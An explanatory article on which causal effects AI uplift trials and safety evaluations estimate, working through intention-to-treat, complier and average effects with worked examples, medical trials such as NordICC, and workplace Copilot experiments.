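# Which causal effect do AI uplift trials and safety evaluations report?

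## What is an estimand, and which ones can a study of AI report?

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study is designed to estimate. It specifies which effect, on which outcome, for whom, and against what comparison. The term comes from statistics, and drug regulators have built guidance around it because two sound analyses of the same trial can give different numbers for "the effect" of a medicine when they answer different questions.

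Readers can easily mistake the result of an AI study for the effect of AI, or of a safety measure, in general. An uplift trial gives some participants access to an AI system, withholds it from others, and compares how well the two groups do at a task. Uplift is the change in human performance that access causes, relative to a stated comparison such as internet search. In a red-team study, people or automated programs attack a model to draw out behaviour that its developer has tried to prevent. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. An evaluation of safety training compares a model that has had extra training, for example to make it refuse harmful requests, with a model that has not.

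The word "uplift" adds to the confusion because leading organisations use it differently, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) shows. The research institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for studies of how bad actors might use AI to cause real harm. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has applied it to the change in a model's performance from one version to the next, which is not an effect on people.

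### Potential outcomes and randomisation

When a participant tries to complete a laboratory protocol, Y(1) is the result that person would get with an AI assistant, and Y(0) is the result the same person would get without one. These are the person's potential outcomes, and the effect of the AI on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). A researcher sees only one of the two outcomes, because the participant works either with the assistant or without it. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, conclude that researchers have to compare different people and estimate average effects instead of individual ones.

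Comparing different groups of people is reliable only if the groups are alike. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, contrasts two traditions: statisticians started from farm experiments, where chance decided which plot got which fertiliser, while economists started from the choices people make. In a model that A. D. Roy published in 1951, people become hunters or fishermen depending on which job suits them better, so the gap between the two groups' catches does not show what anyone would gain by switching. People who choose to use AI may likewise differ from people who do not, in skill or in the kind of work they do. Random assignment removes this problem because a coin toss cannot depend on anyone's potential outcomes. Apart from chance differences, the two arms of a trial then have the same average Y(0) and Y(1). If everyone also follows the assignment, the difference between the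 arms' average results is an unbiased estimate of the average effect.

The notation assumes that one participant's result does not depend on what the other participants receive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, describes how an uplift trial can violate this assumption. Participants who know each other or work in the same place may talk about the task, and the control group then gets indirect help from the AI.

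The unit that has potential outcomes can be a task or a court case rather than a person. A trial can randomise tasks, so that one programmer does some with AI and some without. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised court cases. In some first hearings after an arrest, chosen at random, a judge received an algorithm's recommendation on whether to require cash bail. The treatment was giving the judge this advice, which the judge could ignore. The judge's decisions departed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points and left the judge's error rate unchanged. The effect of letting the algorithm decide is a separate estimand from the effect of advising the judge. The study also examined letting the algorithm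 decide, and found that it did worse than the judge.

In a red-team study, the unit is usually a prompt or an attempted attack. The rule that only one potential outcome can be observed per unit is looser for software, because a researcher can send the same prompt to a model with a safeguard and to a copy without it. But a model's replies often vary between runs, so each run shows only one draw, and the quantity to compare is the probability of a forbidden reply under each condition. Safety training changes the whole model, so the treated unit is the trained model, and a thousand test prompts sent to it give a thousand measurements of one unit.

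### Estimand, estimator and estimate

The US Food and Drug Administration's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) distinguishes the estimand, which is the quantity to be estimated, from the estimator, which is the method of analysis, and the estimate, which is the resulting number. For an uplift trial, the estimand might be how much offering AI to biology students changes their success rate. Subtracting one arm's success rate from the other's is an estimator, and "7 percentage points" is an estimate. A bigger trial brings the estimate closer to the quantity the estimator targets, but it doesn't correct an estimator that targets the wrong quantity.

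The choice of estimator can change the estimand unintentionally. Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal (2026) show this in *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, using data from Oregon's 2008 lottery for the right to apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They used three standard methods to estimate how coverage changed the number of outpatient visits over six months. In the full sample of 23,441 people, all three gave about one extra visit. Among the 58 people in three-person households, they gave 4.0, 2.8 and 2.3. These estimates differed because the methods weighted the survey waves differently. The effect in that group was about one visit in the first wave and five or six in the later waves, and the methods gave the first wave 35%, 60% and 72% of the weight. The group is too small, and the standard errors too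 large (above one visit), to learn much about Medicaid from these estimates, but they show that the choice of method can matter greatly in one sample even if it doesn't matter in another.

A researcher can define an estimand without committing to a yes-or-no test. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after trying out its protocol on volunteers, that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. It favours describing how AI changes what people do, because regulators do not currently need a single go/no-go answer. This is a fair objection to significance tests on small samples, but a claim that AI changes people's behaviour is still causal, so it needs a population and a comparison.

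### One trial, four numbers

Imagine a trial with 1,000 people in each arm. Researchers give the treatment arm an AI assistant and tell the control arm to work without AI. Some people ignore the instruction, and the standard way to describe them is by what they would do under either assignment. A complier uses AI only if assigned it. An always-taker uses it regardless, which in a control arm might mean opening a commercial chatbot at home in the evening. A never-taker does not use it even when it is on the desk. Let the three groups have these shares and success rates:

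| Group | Share of sample | Success without AI | Success with AI | Effect of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 40% | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Always-takers | 10% | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Never-takers | 50% | 20% | 22% | 2 points |

The **average treatment effect (ATE)** is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in a stated population. It compares a world in which all of them use AI with a world in which none do. Here it is 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.5 × 2 = 12 percentage points.

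The **intention-to-treat effect (ITT)** is the average effect of being assigned or offered the treatment, whether or not people use it. In the treatment arm, 200 of the 400 compliers succeed, as do 80 of the 100 always-takers and 100 of the 500 never-takers, who don't use the assistant. That is 380 successes among 1,000 people, or 38%. In the control arm, the compliers work without the assistant and only 120 succeed, while the other two groups behave and succeed as they do in the treatment arm. The total is 300 successes, or 30%. The ITT is therefore 8 percentage points, all of it from the compliers, because assignment changes only their behaviour.

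The **local average treatment effect (LATE)** is the average effect of the treatment on compliers only, 20 points in the table. Researchers cannot pick the compliers out one by one, but they can see that 50% of the treatment arm used AI against 10% of the control arm. The difference, 40%, is the compliers' share, and 8 divided by 0.4 gives 20. (This step needs assumptions, among them that nobody does the opposite of what they are told.)

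A **per-protocol analysis** keeps only the participants who followed the rules of their arm. In the treatment arm, those are the 500 people who used AI, and 280 of them (56%) succeeded. In the control arm, they are the 900 people who did not use AI, and 220 of them (24.4%) succeeded. The difference is about 32 percentage points.

No group in the table gains 32 points, and even the always-takers gain only 30. The 32-point figure combines the effect of using AI with a difference between the people being compared. Had the 500 users in the treatment arm worked without AI, 34% of them would have succeeded, so using it gained them 22 points on average. The other 9.6 points or so arise because these users would have done better than the control arm's non-users even without AI. Many of those non-users are never-takers, who do badly at this task with or without AI.

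Medical writers disagree about the purpose of the naive per-protocol analysis, which drops the participants who broke the protocol and takes the difference in outcomes between those left in each arm. *Why intention-to-treat matters*, a 2026 explainer, says it addresses the effect among participants who adhere to treatment, but warns that it can overstate the benefit. The FDA goes further and doubts that any relevant estimand corresponds to it, since the people left in the two arms may not be similar. The worked example supports the FDA. The effect of following the protocol is a legitimate thing to ask about, but this analysis does not in general estimate it. Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues (2023), in *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials*, add that the method discards information, since excluding patients who stop taking a drug because it does not work hides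 the drug's failure.

The table also contains figures that no such trial could record. A trial cannot observe the never-takers' 22% with the AI, because they never use it, or the always-takers' 50% without it, because they always do. The ITT, the LATE and the per-protocol figure can be calculated from the trial's records, but the ATE of 12 cannot. As Imbens points out, any point estimate for those two groups has to rest on extrapolation.

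*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* defines its subject as trials that measure the causal effect of "AI access or use". That wording is loose enough to cover three different effects. In the example, the effect of access is 8 points, and the effect of use is 20 points for compliers and 12 for everyone.

### Subgroups and target populations

Effects that differ between people, tasks or prompts are heterogeneous treatment effects. The **conditional average treatment effect (CATE)** is the average effect within a subgroup defined before treatment, such as novices. If half the participants were novices who gained 18 points from using AI and the other half were experts who gained 6, the ATE would still be 12, although neither group gained 12. Researchers can record whether someone is a novice before the trial starts, but they can't record compliance in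 the same way, because it depends on what the person would do under both assignments and researchers see only one of them.

All the averages so far have been over the people in the trial. A decision usually concerns a target population, meaning the people, tasks or prompts that the decision will affect. Randomisation makes the trial's two arms resemble each other, but it doesn't make them resemble the target population. Suppose that 50% of the target population are compliers, 40% are always-takers and 10% are never-takers, with the same success rates as in the table. The ATE there would be 22.2 points instead of 12, and the effect of offering access would be 10 points instead of 8, even though the AI's effect within each group is the same.

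Imbens gives the analogy of a researcher who wants the average effect of a medicine on everyone but has a trial that enrolled only men. The researcher should report the result for men and acknowledge the limitation. In AI, the temptation is to generalize beyond the people and models studied. Studies often recruit whoever is convenient, and models change quickly, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as evidence about one particular configuration of people, task and model.

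### The five attributes of an estimand

Drug regulators turned these distinctions into a form that a trial's designers can fill in. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug trials, completed the guideline E9(R1) in November 2019, and the FDA adopted it in May 2021. The text describes an estimand through its treatment, population, variable and summary measure, together with the handling of "intercurrent events". These are events after treatment begins that change what a measurement means, or whether it exists. Training slides from ICH (2021) set them out as a fifth attribute. All five carry over to AI:

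| Attribute | In a diabetes trial | In a study of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients with type 2 diabetes | Who: novices, working programmers, or a set of prompts |
| Treatment | The drug, and the placebo or other drug it competes with | Which model, with which safeguards, against which alternative |
| Variable | Change in a blood-sugar measure by week 26 | Which task, and what counts as success |
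| Intercurrent events | Stopping the drug; taking rescue medication | What happens when people do not use the model, use a different one, or meet a refusal |
| Summary measure | Difference in means | Which scale: percentage points, a ratio of risks, a ratio of odds |

Intercurrent events are the least familiar of the five. Keene and colleagues discuss PIONEER-1, a trial that compared the diabetes drug semaglutide with placebo. Patients whose blood sugar stayed too high could take rescue medication, and the trial's designers expected this to happen more often in the placebo group. One estimand includes the effects of the rescue medication, and another is the effect semaglutide would have had if nobody had taken the rescue medication. Keene and colleagues conclude that there is no single "true" treatment effect. A control participant in an AI uplift trial who gives up on internet search and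 uses a chatbot is much like a placebo patient who needs rescue medication.

The guideline offers five strategies for such events, and they can treat a model's refusal to answer very differently. Under a treatment-policy strategy, researchers score the participant's final result whatever happened along the way, so refusals count as part of the safeguarded model. Under a hypothetical strategy, they estimate what the participant would have achieved had the model not refused. A composite strategy makes the refusal part of the outcome, for instance by scoring it as a failure. A "while on treatment" strategy counts only the progress made before the refusal. A "principal stratum" strategy restricts the question to people whom the model would not have refused, and the LATE belongs to this family.

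The hypothetical version needs particular care because its condition can be ambiguous. The FDA warns that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient does not need it. Similarly, "if the model had not refused" could mean that the developer had removed the safeguards or that the user had found a wording that got past them, and a user skilled enough to do that may also be better at the task. The ATE is ambiguous too, because it includes the success rate never-takers would have if they used AI, which could depend on whether an employer ordered them to use it or a trainer showed them how.

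The guideline defines intercurrent events as events after treatment *initiation*, which leaves a gap that matters more for AI than for most drugs. Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, asked ICH whether this should read "after treatment assignment", since patients sometimes withdraw between the two. A participant who receives a login but never opens the assistant has not initiated treatment. Read literally, the definition leaves out these never-takers, who make up half the sample in the worked example, so a study of AI should count intercurrent events from assignment.

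A participant who stops using the assistant but finishes the test has had an intercurrent event, and researchers must specify how to treat that person's score when they define the estimand. Leaving the study before the test instead creates missing data, which researchers must handle when they choose an estimator.

The choice of summary measure can change how large an effect seems, even when everything else is fixed. In the worked example, assignment to AI raised success from 30% to 38%. That is a difference of 8 percentage points and a risk ratio of 1.27, meaning that success became 27% more likely. The odds, p/(1−p), rose from 0.43 to 0.61, which gives an odds ratio of 1.43. A press release could report "8 points", "27%" or "43%" from the same 680 successes, and a reader who mistook the odds ratio for a risk ratio would overstate the relative gain by more than half.

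## When does a trial measure only those who complied, and how far is that from the average?

When some participants ignore their assignment, dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in use between the arms gives the effect on compliers alone. In the opening example, the effect on compliers was 20 percentage points, while the average effect was 12. Imbens and Angrist published the theorem behind this division in 1994. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) explains it for studies in which researchers can assign a treatment but cannot make people take it. Economists call the assignment an instrumental variable, or instrument, meaning that it affects the outcome only by changing who takes the treatment.

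### From the effect of the offer to the effect on compliers

Let Z be 1 for participants in the AI arm and 0 for those in the control arm. D(1) is 1 if a person would use AI in the AI arm, and 0 if not. D(0) records in the same way what that person would do in the control arm. The person's result under assignment Z is then

Y(0) + D(Z) × [Y(1) − Y(0)],

which is the result without AI, plus the effect of AI if the person uses it. Subtracting the result under Z = 0 from the result under Z = 1 removes Y(0) and leaves

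[D(1) − D(0)] × [Y(1) − Y(0)].

The first bracket is 1 for a complier and 0 for an always-taker or a never-taker. It is −1 for a defier, someone who would use AI only in the control arm. Averaging over the sample gives

ITT = (share of compliers × effect on compliers) − (share of defiers × effect on defiers).

The difference in use between the arms is the average of the first bracket, which equals the share of compliers minus the share of defiers. If there are no defiers, this difference is the share of compliers, and the ITT is that share multiplied by the LATE. Dividing the ITT by the difference in use then gives the LATE.

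A similar subtraction recovers the compliers' success rates. In the opening example, 28% of the AI arm used AI and succeeded, compared with 8% of the control arm. The extra 20% of the sample must be compliers who succeed with AI, and they are half of all compliers. In the control arm, 22% succeeded without AI, compared with 10% of the AI arm. The difference, 12% of the sample, is the compliers who succeed without AI, and they are 30% of all compliers. These rates of 50% and 30% match the table that the example started from.

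### Where AI trials strain the assumptions

Because researchers assign people to the arms at random, the arms are comparable at the start of a trial, but they may not be by the end. If some people in the control arm leave because they wanted the AI, those who stay no longer match the AI arm.

The exclusion restriction requires assignment to affect a person's result only by changing whether that person uses AI. Imbens calls this the most critical and typically the most controversial assumption, and randomisation does not guarantee it. A placebo trial can protect it by hiding who got the drug, but participants in an AI trial know which arm they are in. Never-takers in the AI arm may learn something about the task from a training session. Always-takers in that arm may use the stronger model that the trial provides instead of the free chatbot they would otherwise have used. Jones argues in *The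 Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* that in some common settings the assumption is likely to fail in exactly these two groups. Dividing the ITT by the share of compliers then magnifies the error. If the training session raised never-takers' success by 2 points, the ITT in the example would rise from 8 to 9, and the estimated LATE from 20 to 22.5.

Monotonicity means that there are no defiers. This is plausible when assignment simply makes AI easier to get, but less plausible when assignment determines who decides whether a person gets it. Imbens and Angrist imagine two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. One may be more lenient overall but still reject some people whom the other would accept. A company would have the same problem if it sent requests for AI access to randomly chosen managers.

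Defiers enter the formula with a minus sign, so they can reverse the sign of the estimate. Słoczyński and colleagues give an example in which 20% of one half of the sample are compliers, who gain 1 unit each, and 10% of the other half are defiers, who gain 4. Everyone whose treatment depends on the assignment would benefit from being treated, yet the ratio is −2. They also reanalyse data on bail judges, where defiers are likely. The standard estimate is that pretrial detention adds about 666 days to a defendant's later incarceration. Estimators that allow for some defiers give 51 to 56 days, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Imbens notes that a few defiers among many compliers distort the estimate much less.

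Interference between participants, such as help that leaks to the control arm, also biases the ratio, because the people who receive that help aren't counted as users. If such leaks raised the control arm's success from 30% to 32%, the ITT would fall from 8 to 6 percentage points and the estimated LATE from 20 to 15. Interference also makes it hard to predict from a small trial what would happen if everyone had AI. Imbens mentions an experiment in which Crépon and colleagues varied the scale of job training across labour markets, and the average effect changed substantially with scale.

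Finally, assignment has to change use by enough to give a usable estimate. Imbens works through a trial in which randomly chosen physicians received letters encouraging them to vaccinate their patients against flu. The letters raised vaccination from about 19% to 31%, so only 12% of the 2,861 patients were compliers. Flu-related hospital visits fell by 1.5 points, with a standard error of 1.1. Dividing by 0.12 gives a LATE of −12.5 points with a standard error of 9.0, which is too imprecise to establish any effect. As chatbots spread, AI trials run the same risk, because each control participant who uses one anyway shrinks the difference in use between the arms.

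Researchers can partly test these assumptions. If they hold, the letters lead some patients to get vaccinated and stop none from doing so, so the share of patients who are vaccinated and then hospitalised cannot be lower with letters than without. It was slightly lower, at 2.11% with letters and 2.16% without, but the difference was not statistically significant. A clear violation would refute the assumptions, but Słoczyński and colleagues warn that passing such a test does not validate them.

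### Who the compliers are

Researchers usually cannot tell which participants are compliers, because users in the AI arm may be always-takers and non-users in the control arm may be never-takers. If the control arm has no way of getting AI, every user in the AI arm is a complier. But *Complier General Causal Effect in Randomized Controlled Trials with One-Sided Noncompliance* (Tang, Ma and Zhao, 2026) shows that researchers still cannot tell which control participants are compliers, and that the data do not determine the effect on the whole population.

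The compliers' average traits are easier to learn. In any group defined before the trial, the share of participants who are compliers equals the difference in usage rates between the arms. Suppose half the participants are novices and half are experts, and assignment raises use by 60 percentage points among novices and 20 among experts. Novice compliers are 30% of the sample and expert compliers are 10%. Novices therefore make up three-quarters of the compliers but only half of the participants, so the LATE is mostly an effect on novices.

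Measuring only compliers also complicates comparisons between subgroups. Suppose the LATE is 25 points for novices and 10 for experts. The gap could come from experience, or from nearly every novice accepting the offer while only the keenest experts do. Huber and Lee (2026), in *Informative Local Average Treatment Effects Using Propensity Scores*, propose comparing subgroups at the same pair of usage rates, one for each arm. This holds fixed the range of unobserved willingness that defines a complier, though other characteristics may still differ.

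### How far the average could be from the LATE

The ATE needs two numbers that the trial cannot supply: the always-takers' success rate without AI, here called a, and the never-takers' success rate with it, b. In percentage points, the opening example gives

ATE = 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × (80 − a) + 0.5 × (b − 20).

The unknowns a and b must both lie between 0 and 100. The ATE is lowest if every always-taker would succeed without AI and every never-taker would fail with it (a = 100 and b = 0), which gives 8 − 2 − 10 = −4. It is highest if a = 0 and b = 100, which gives 8 + 8 + 40 = 56. The trial's data are therefore consistent with any average effect from −4 to +56 percentage points, a range that includes zero, the true ATE of 12 and the LATE of 20.

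The range is 60 points wide because 60% of the sample are not compliers, and recruiting more people of the same kind would not narrow it. In the flu trial, where 88% of patients were not compliers, Imbens puts the average effect of vaccination on hospital visits between −24 and +64 points.

Further assumptions narrow the range. If AI never turns a success into a failure, then a cannot exceed 80 and b cannot fall below 20, so the lower bound rises from −4 to 8. That assumption would be hard to defend for a model that sometimes gives confident wrong answers. To get a single number, researchers can assume that people with the same recorded traits gain equally from AI whether or not they would choose to use it. Huber and Lee say this kind of restriction is what lets researchers move from the complier effect to the population average. The assumption is doubtful wherever people decide whether to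 use AI by how much they expect to gain. It is far from true in the opening example, where compliers gain 20 points and never-takers gain 2.

### When use is a matter of degree

The derivation treats use as yes or no, but one worker might use an office assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a single meeting while another uses it all day. *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* (Angrist and Imbens, 1995) extends the theorem to treatments that vary in amount. Dividing the ITT by the difference in average use between the two assigned groups gives a weighted average of the effects of one extra unit of use. If use is measured in hours, for example, the effect of going from one hour to two gets more weight the more people the assignment moves from below two hours to two or more.

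Their example uses American laws that let pupils leave school at a certain birthday, so men born late in the year had to complete slightly more schooling than men born early in it. In the 1970 census data, earnings rose by 5.3% per extra year of schooling, a figure that comes mainly from men with 8 to 12 years. At most about 2% of the sample completed the eleventh grade because of when they were born. An AI trial that logs use could plot the same weights and show, for example, that assignment turned many non-users into occasional users but created few heavy users.

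Classifying people as "users" or "non-users" by how much they use an assistant inflates the estimate relative to the effect of one unit of use, and can inflate it beyond any effect in the data. Suppose that each weekly hour with an assistant adds 5 points to a score. An offer moves 20% of workers from no use to three hours, and another 20% from no use to two. The ITT is 0.2 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 points. If the researchers count only people with at least three hours as users, the share of users differs between the arms by 20 percentage points. Dividing the ITT by that difference gives an effect of 25 points, although nobody gained more than 15. The estimate is too high because the numerator includes the two-hour workers' gains, while the denominator leaves those workers out. It still has the right sign if the offer lowers nobody's use.

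### How covariates reweight the estimate

Some trials assign AI with different probabilities in different groups, so researchers have to adjust for group membership. Słoczyński and colleagues show that the standard regression for this adjustment gives extra weight to groups in which the chance of assignment is closer to 50%. The LATE weights each group by its number of compliers, but the regression also multiplies that weight by p(1 − p), where p is the group's probability of assignment.

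Suppose a trial has equal numbers of novices and experts, with the same share of compliers in each group. Researchers assign AI to 50% of the novices and 90% of the experts. Novice compliers gain 30 points and expert compliers gain 10, so the LATE is 20. The standard regression weights the groups by 0.25 and 0.09, and gives 24.7. Researchers can recover the LATE by computing the effects of assignment on success and on use within each group, averaging each effect across groups by group size, and then dividing the average effect on success by the average effect on use.

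The estimate also depends on how covariates enter the model. Słoczyński and colleagues re-estimated whether holding a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, makes people more likely to hold a separate retirement account. The standard regression gave a statistically significant increase of 2.7 percentage points. With the same covariates, methods designed to estimate the LATE gave increases of 1.7 or 1.8 points, neither of them significant. When the researchers let age and income enter more flexibly, the standard estimate also fell to 1.7. They advise against calling every instrumental-variables estimate "the LATE".

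### Is a LATE worth reporting?

Some prominent economists think that researchers who report the local average treatment effect (LATE) are answering a question nobody chose. Deaton writes in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development* (2010) that he finds it hard to make any sense of the LATE. He compares its users to people who control a lamp, let its light fall anywhere, and then declare that whatever it shows is what they were looking for. James Heckman and Sergio Urzua complained in 2009 that the method hides the limits of the data behind "an effect" that is often hard to relate to an interesting economic question.

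Imbens (2009), in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, concedes that the LATE is often not what researchers set out to estimate, but argues that a credible answer for part of the population is better than one with little credibility for all of it. He adds that the compliers are sometimes the right group. The Vietnam-era draft lottery, for instance, identifies the effect of military service on men who served only because of their lottery number. A government that wanted to compensate men for being drafted would need that effect, but one planning a universal draft would need the average effect over everyone.

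Deaton's objection is more persuasive for studies that exploit an accident, such as a birthday, than for a trial whose offer resembles a real policy. If an employer makes the same offer to similar staff, it will lead the same kind of people to start using AI, and the LATE is the average gain per additional user. The LATE is much less useful to an employer who plans to make AI compulsory, because the never-takers would have to use it too. In a trial of dangerous uses, the compliers are people who avoid AI when a researcher asks them to, so they poorly represent determined attackers.

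Imbens's defence of the LATE is weaker on credibility, because the LATE requires the exclusion restriction and monotonicity, while the ITT requires neither. He acknowledges this in his later review and quotes the statistician David Freedman's advice to begin with the ITT. But he argues that the LATE may be closer to what people ultimately want to know, which is a good reason to report both.

He also has a sound reply to those who would publish only bounds on the ATE. Take two trials in which half the participants are compliers and half are never-takers. In one trial, AI lowers the compliers' success by 25 points, and never-takers succeed 25% of the time without it. In the other, AI raises the compliers' success by 25 points, and never-takers succeed 75% of the time. The bounds are −25 to +25 in both, although AI harmed the compliers in one trial and helped them in the other. (The figures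 in Imbens's own illustration do not produce matching bounds, but these do.)

The critics have a better case against how researchers have presented such estimates. According to a World Bank blog post, Aronow and Carnegie reviewed 34 political science articles that used instrumental variables, and only two mentioned that the effect was a LATE. Readers of the other 32 could easily have mistaken a local effect for a general one.

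Deaton, in *Instruments of development*, further argues that experiments have no special ability to produce credible knowledge. Imbens answers that where an experiment is possible, researchers gain nothing by letting people choose their own treatment. The opening example supports Imbens on this point, because comparing people who used AI with people who did not gave an estimate of 32 points, more than any group gained.

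### The NordICC colonoscopy trial

Readers can draw very different conclusions from a study that reports both the effect of an offer and an effect of use, as a large medical trial shows. In *Effect of Colonoscopy Screening on Risks of Colorectal Cancer and Related Death*, Bretthauer, Løberg and colleagues (2022) report on the NordICC trial, which followed 84,585 people aged 55 to 64 in Poland, Norway and Sweden for about ten years. The researchers invited 28,220 of them to have one screening colonoscopy and left the rest to usual care. Only 42% of the invited group attended.

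| Ten-year risk | Without screening | With screening | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer, ITT | 1.20% | 0.98% | 18% |
| Death from it, ITT | 0.31% | 0.28% | 10%, not statistically significant |
| Colorectal cancer, adjusted per-protocol | 1.22% | 0.84% | 31% |
| Death from it, adjusted per-protocol | 0.30% | 0.15% | 50% |

In the ITT rows, "with screening" means invited to screening. The adjusted per-protocol rows estimate what would have happened if everyone in the invited group had attended. Unlike the naive per-protocol analysis, the adjusted analysis is meant to correct for differences between those who attended and those who did not.

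The news site STAT reported that colonoscopy had failed to reduce cancer deaths in a gold-standard trial, while American gastroenterology societies cited the 31% and 50% reductions as support for screening. STAT treated the effect of an invitation as the effect of the procedure. A health ministry deciding whether to send invitations needs the ITT, if it expects similar attendance, but a patient deciding whether to attend needs the effect of the colonoscopy itself.

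The LATE is a check on the second reading. If invitations work only through attendance, and hardly anyone in usual care had a screening colonoscopy, dividing the ITT by 0.42 gives the effect on people who attend when invited. Screening lowered their risk of cancer by about 0.52 percentage points and their risk of death by about 0.07. The adjusted per-protocol reductions are 0.38 and 0.15 points. The two sets of figures agree only if screening would lower the risk of cancer about half as much in people who declined the invitation as in attenders, but the risk of death about three times as much. Deaths were rare enough for chance to explain this odd pattern, but attenders may also have been healthier to begin with in ways that the adjustment missed. The 50% reduction in deaths is therefore less certain than the 31% reduction in cancers.

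## Do workplace trials report the effect of having AI or of using it?

A company can choose at random which workers get an AI tool, but those workers may not use it, just as most people invited to have a colonoscopy in the NordICC trial did not have one. Three large field experiments therefore report two effects each: the effect of access to the tool (the ITT) and the effect of use on compliers (the LATE). The effect of use is 1.4 to 5.6 times as large as the effect of access, depending on the experiment and on who counts as a user.

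### Who counts as a user?

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 firms. About half, chosen at random, got access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which builds generative AI into Outlook, Word, Teams and PowerPoint. The clearest change was in the time they spent on email in Outlook, which had taken nearly 12 hours of the average worker's week.

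Dillon and colleagues have revised the paper at least twice. The saving they report for users has changed a lot, while the saving per worker with access has barely moved:

| Version | Who counts as a user | Weekly email time saved by users (LATE) | Weekly email time saved per worker with access (ITT) | ITT ÷ LATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | "Workers who used the tool" | 3 hours (25%) | 1.4 hours | 47% |
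| Later revision | Workers who used it in more than half of the weeks | 3.6 hours (31%) | 1.3 hours | 36% |
| 2026 revision | Workers who used it, measured in the second half of the trial | 2 hours (17%) | 1.4 hours (12%) | 70% |

The ITT for the 2026 revision comes from Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, a short summary of the paper. The last column estimates the share of workers who became users because they were given access. Under the strict definition, the researchers divide roughly the same total saving among half as many people, so each user seems to save more. The 2026 revision also covers a shorter period, but this can't explain much of the change, because the ITT stayed almost the same.

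The strict definition also violates the exclusion restriction. It counts some occasional users as non-users, such as people who open Copilot in a third of the weeks, so any time Copilot saves them inflates the LATE, as the two-hour workers' gains did in the earlier example.

The size of the error depends on how much these occasional users saved. Suppose, in line with the table, that access turned 36% of workers into regular users and another 34% into occasional ones. The unrounded ITT was 1.29 hours a week. Regular users then saved 3.6 hours if occasional users saved nothing, 2.6 if occasional users saved one hour, and about 1.8 if both groups saved the same amount. So 3.6 hours is best read as an upper limit on what regular users saved, provided that occasional use did not slow anyone down. The looser definition avoids most of this problem, but its two-hour estimate is an average over people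 who use Copilot constantly and people who hardly use it.

Even within one version, the LATEs for different outcomes can describe different groups. Dillon and colleagues measured the time to complete documents only for people who already used Word regularly. For documents with several authors, the ITT was 42 hours saved and the LATE was 73, out of an average of 288. The ITT is 57% of the LATE, compared with 36% for email, so access turned a larger share of this group into regular Copilot users.

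The estimated saving also depends on the outcome measured. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the same experiment, reports that workers who used Copilot saved half an hour a week. That figure covers only time spent reading email, which took the average worker about three hours a week, whereas Dillon and colleagues also count time spent writing it.

Dillon and colleagues do not present a local effect as an average. In both earlier abstracts, they attribute the saving to workers who used the tool and give the ITT in brackets. The 2026 abstract omits the ITT but states that 80% of the workers with access used the tool, so readers can see that the two hours do not apply to everyone.

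### What the 26% rise in developers' output averages

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three experiments with GitHub Copilot, whose 2022–23 version suggested code as a developer typed. The participants were 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer. The paper defines use loosely, counting developers as users from the first time they try the tool, even if they later abandon it.

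The main result is a 26.08% increase in completed tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. A completed task is a pull request, a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review and add to the shared code. Developers in Microsoft's control group averaged 0.86 pull requests a week before the experiment, so the 27% gain estimated there is about one extra pull request every four weeks.

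The 26% is a LATE. In an appendix, Cui and colleagues also report the ITT for two of the firms, using only the weeks before the control groups began to adopt Copilot in large numbers:

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 | 4,867 |
| Effect of use, LATE (standard error) | 27.4% (12.9) | 17.9% (18.7) | 54.0% (42.6) | 26.1% (10.3) |
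| Weight in the combined LATE | 64% | 30% | 6% | |
| Effect of access, ITT (standard error) | 3.9% (3.8) | 9.4% (9.7) | Not reported | 4.7% (3.6) |

None of the ITT estimates is statistically significant. They are small partly because many developers with access to Copilot did not use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the treatment group signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but the company opened access to the control group that April. Over the 29 weeks that the ITT covers, the average difference in use between the arms was about 18 percentage points (the ITT of 3.9% divided by the LATE of 22.2%). Accenture added a training session and asked managers to encourage their teams, and more than 60% of its treatment group adopted Copilot within a couple of months.

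The difference in use shrank once the control groups had access. By January 2024, 75.6% of Microsoft's treatment group and 64.0% of its control group had adopted the tool. At Accenture, the figures in April 2024 were 69.4% and 24.4%. The manufacturer invited all its developers within about six weeks and randomised only the order, so it never had a lasting control group.

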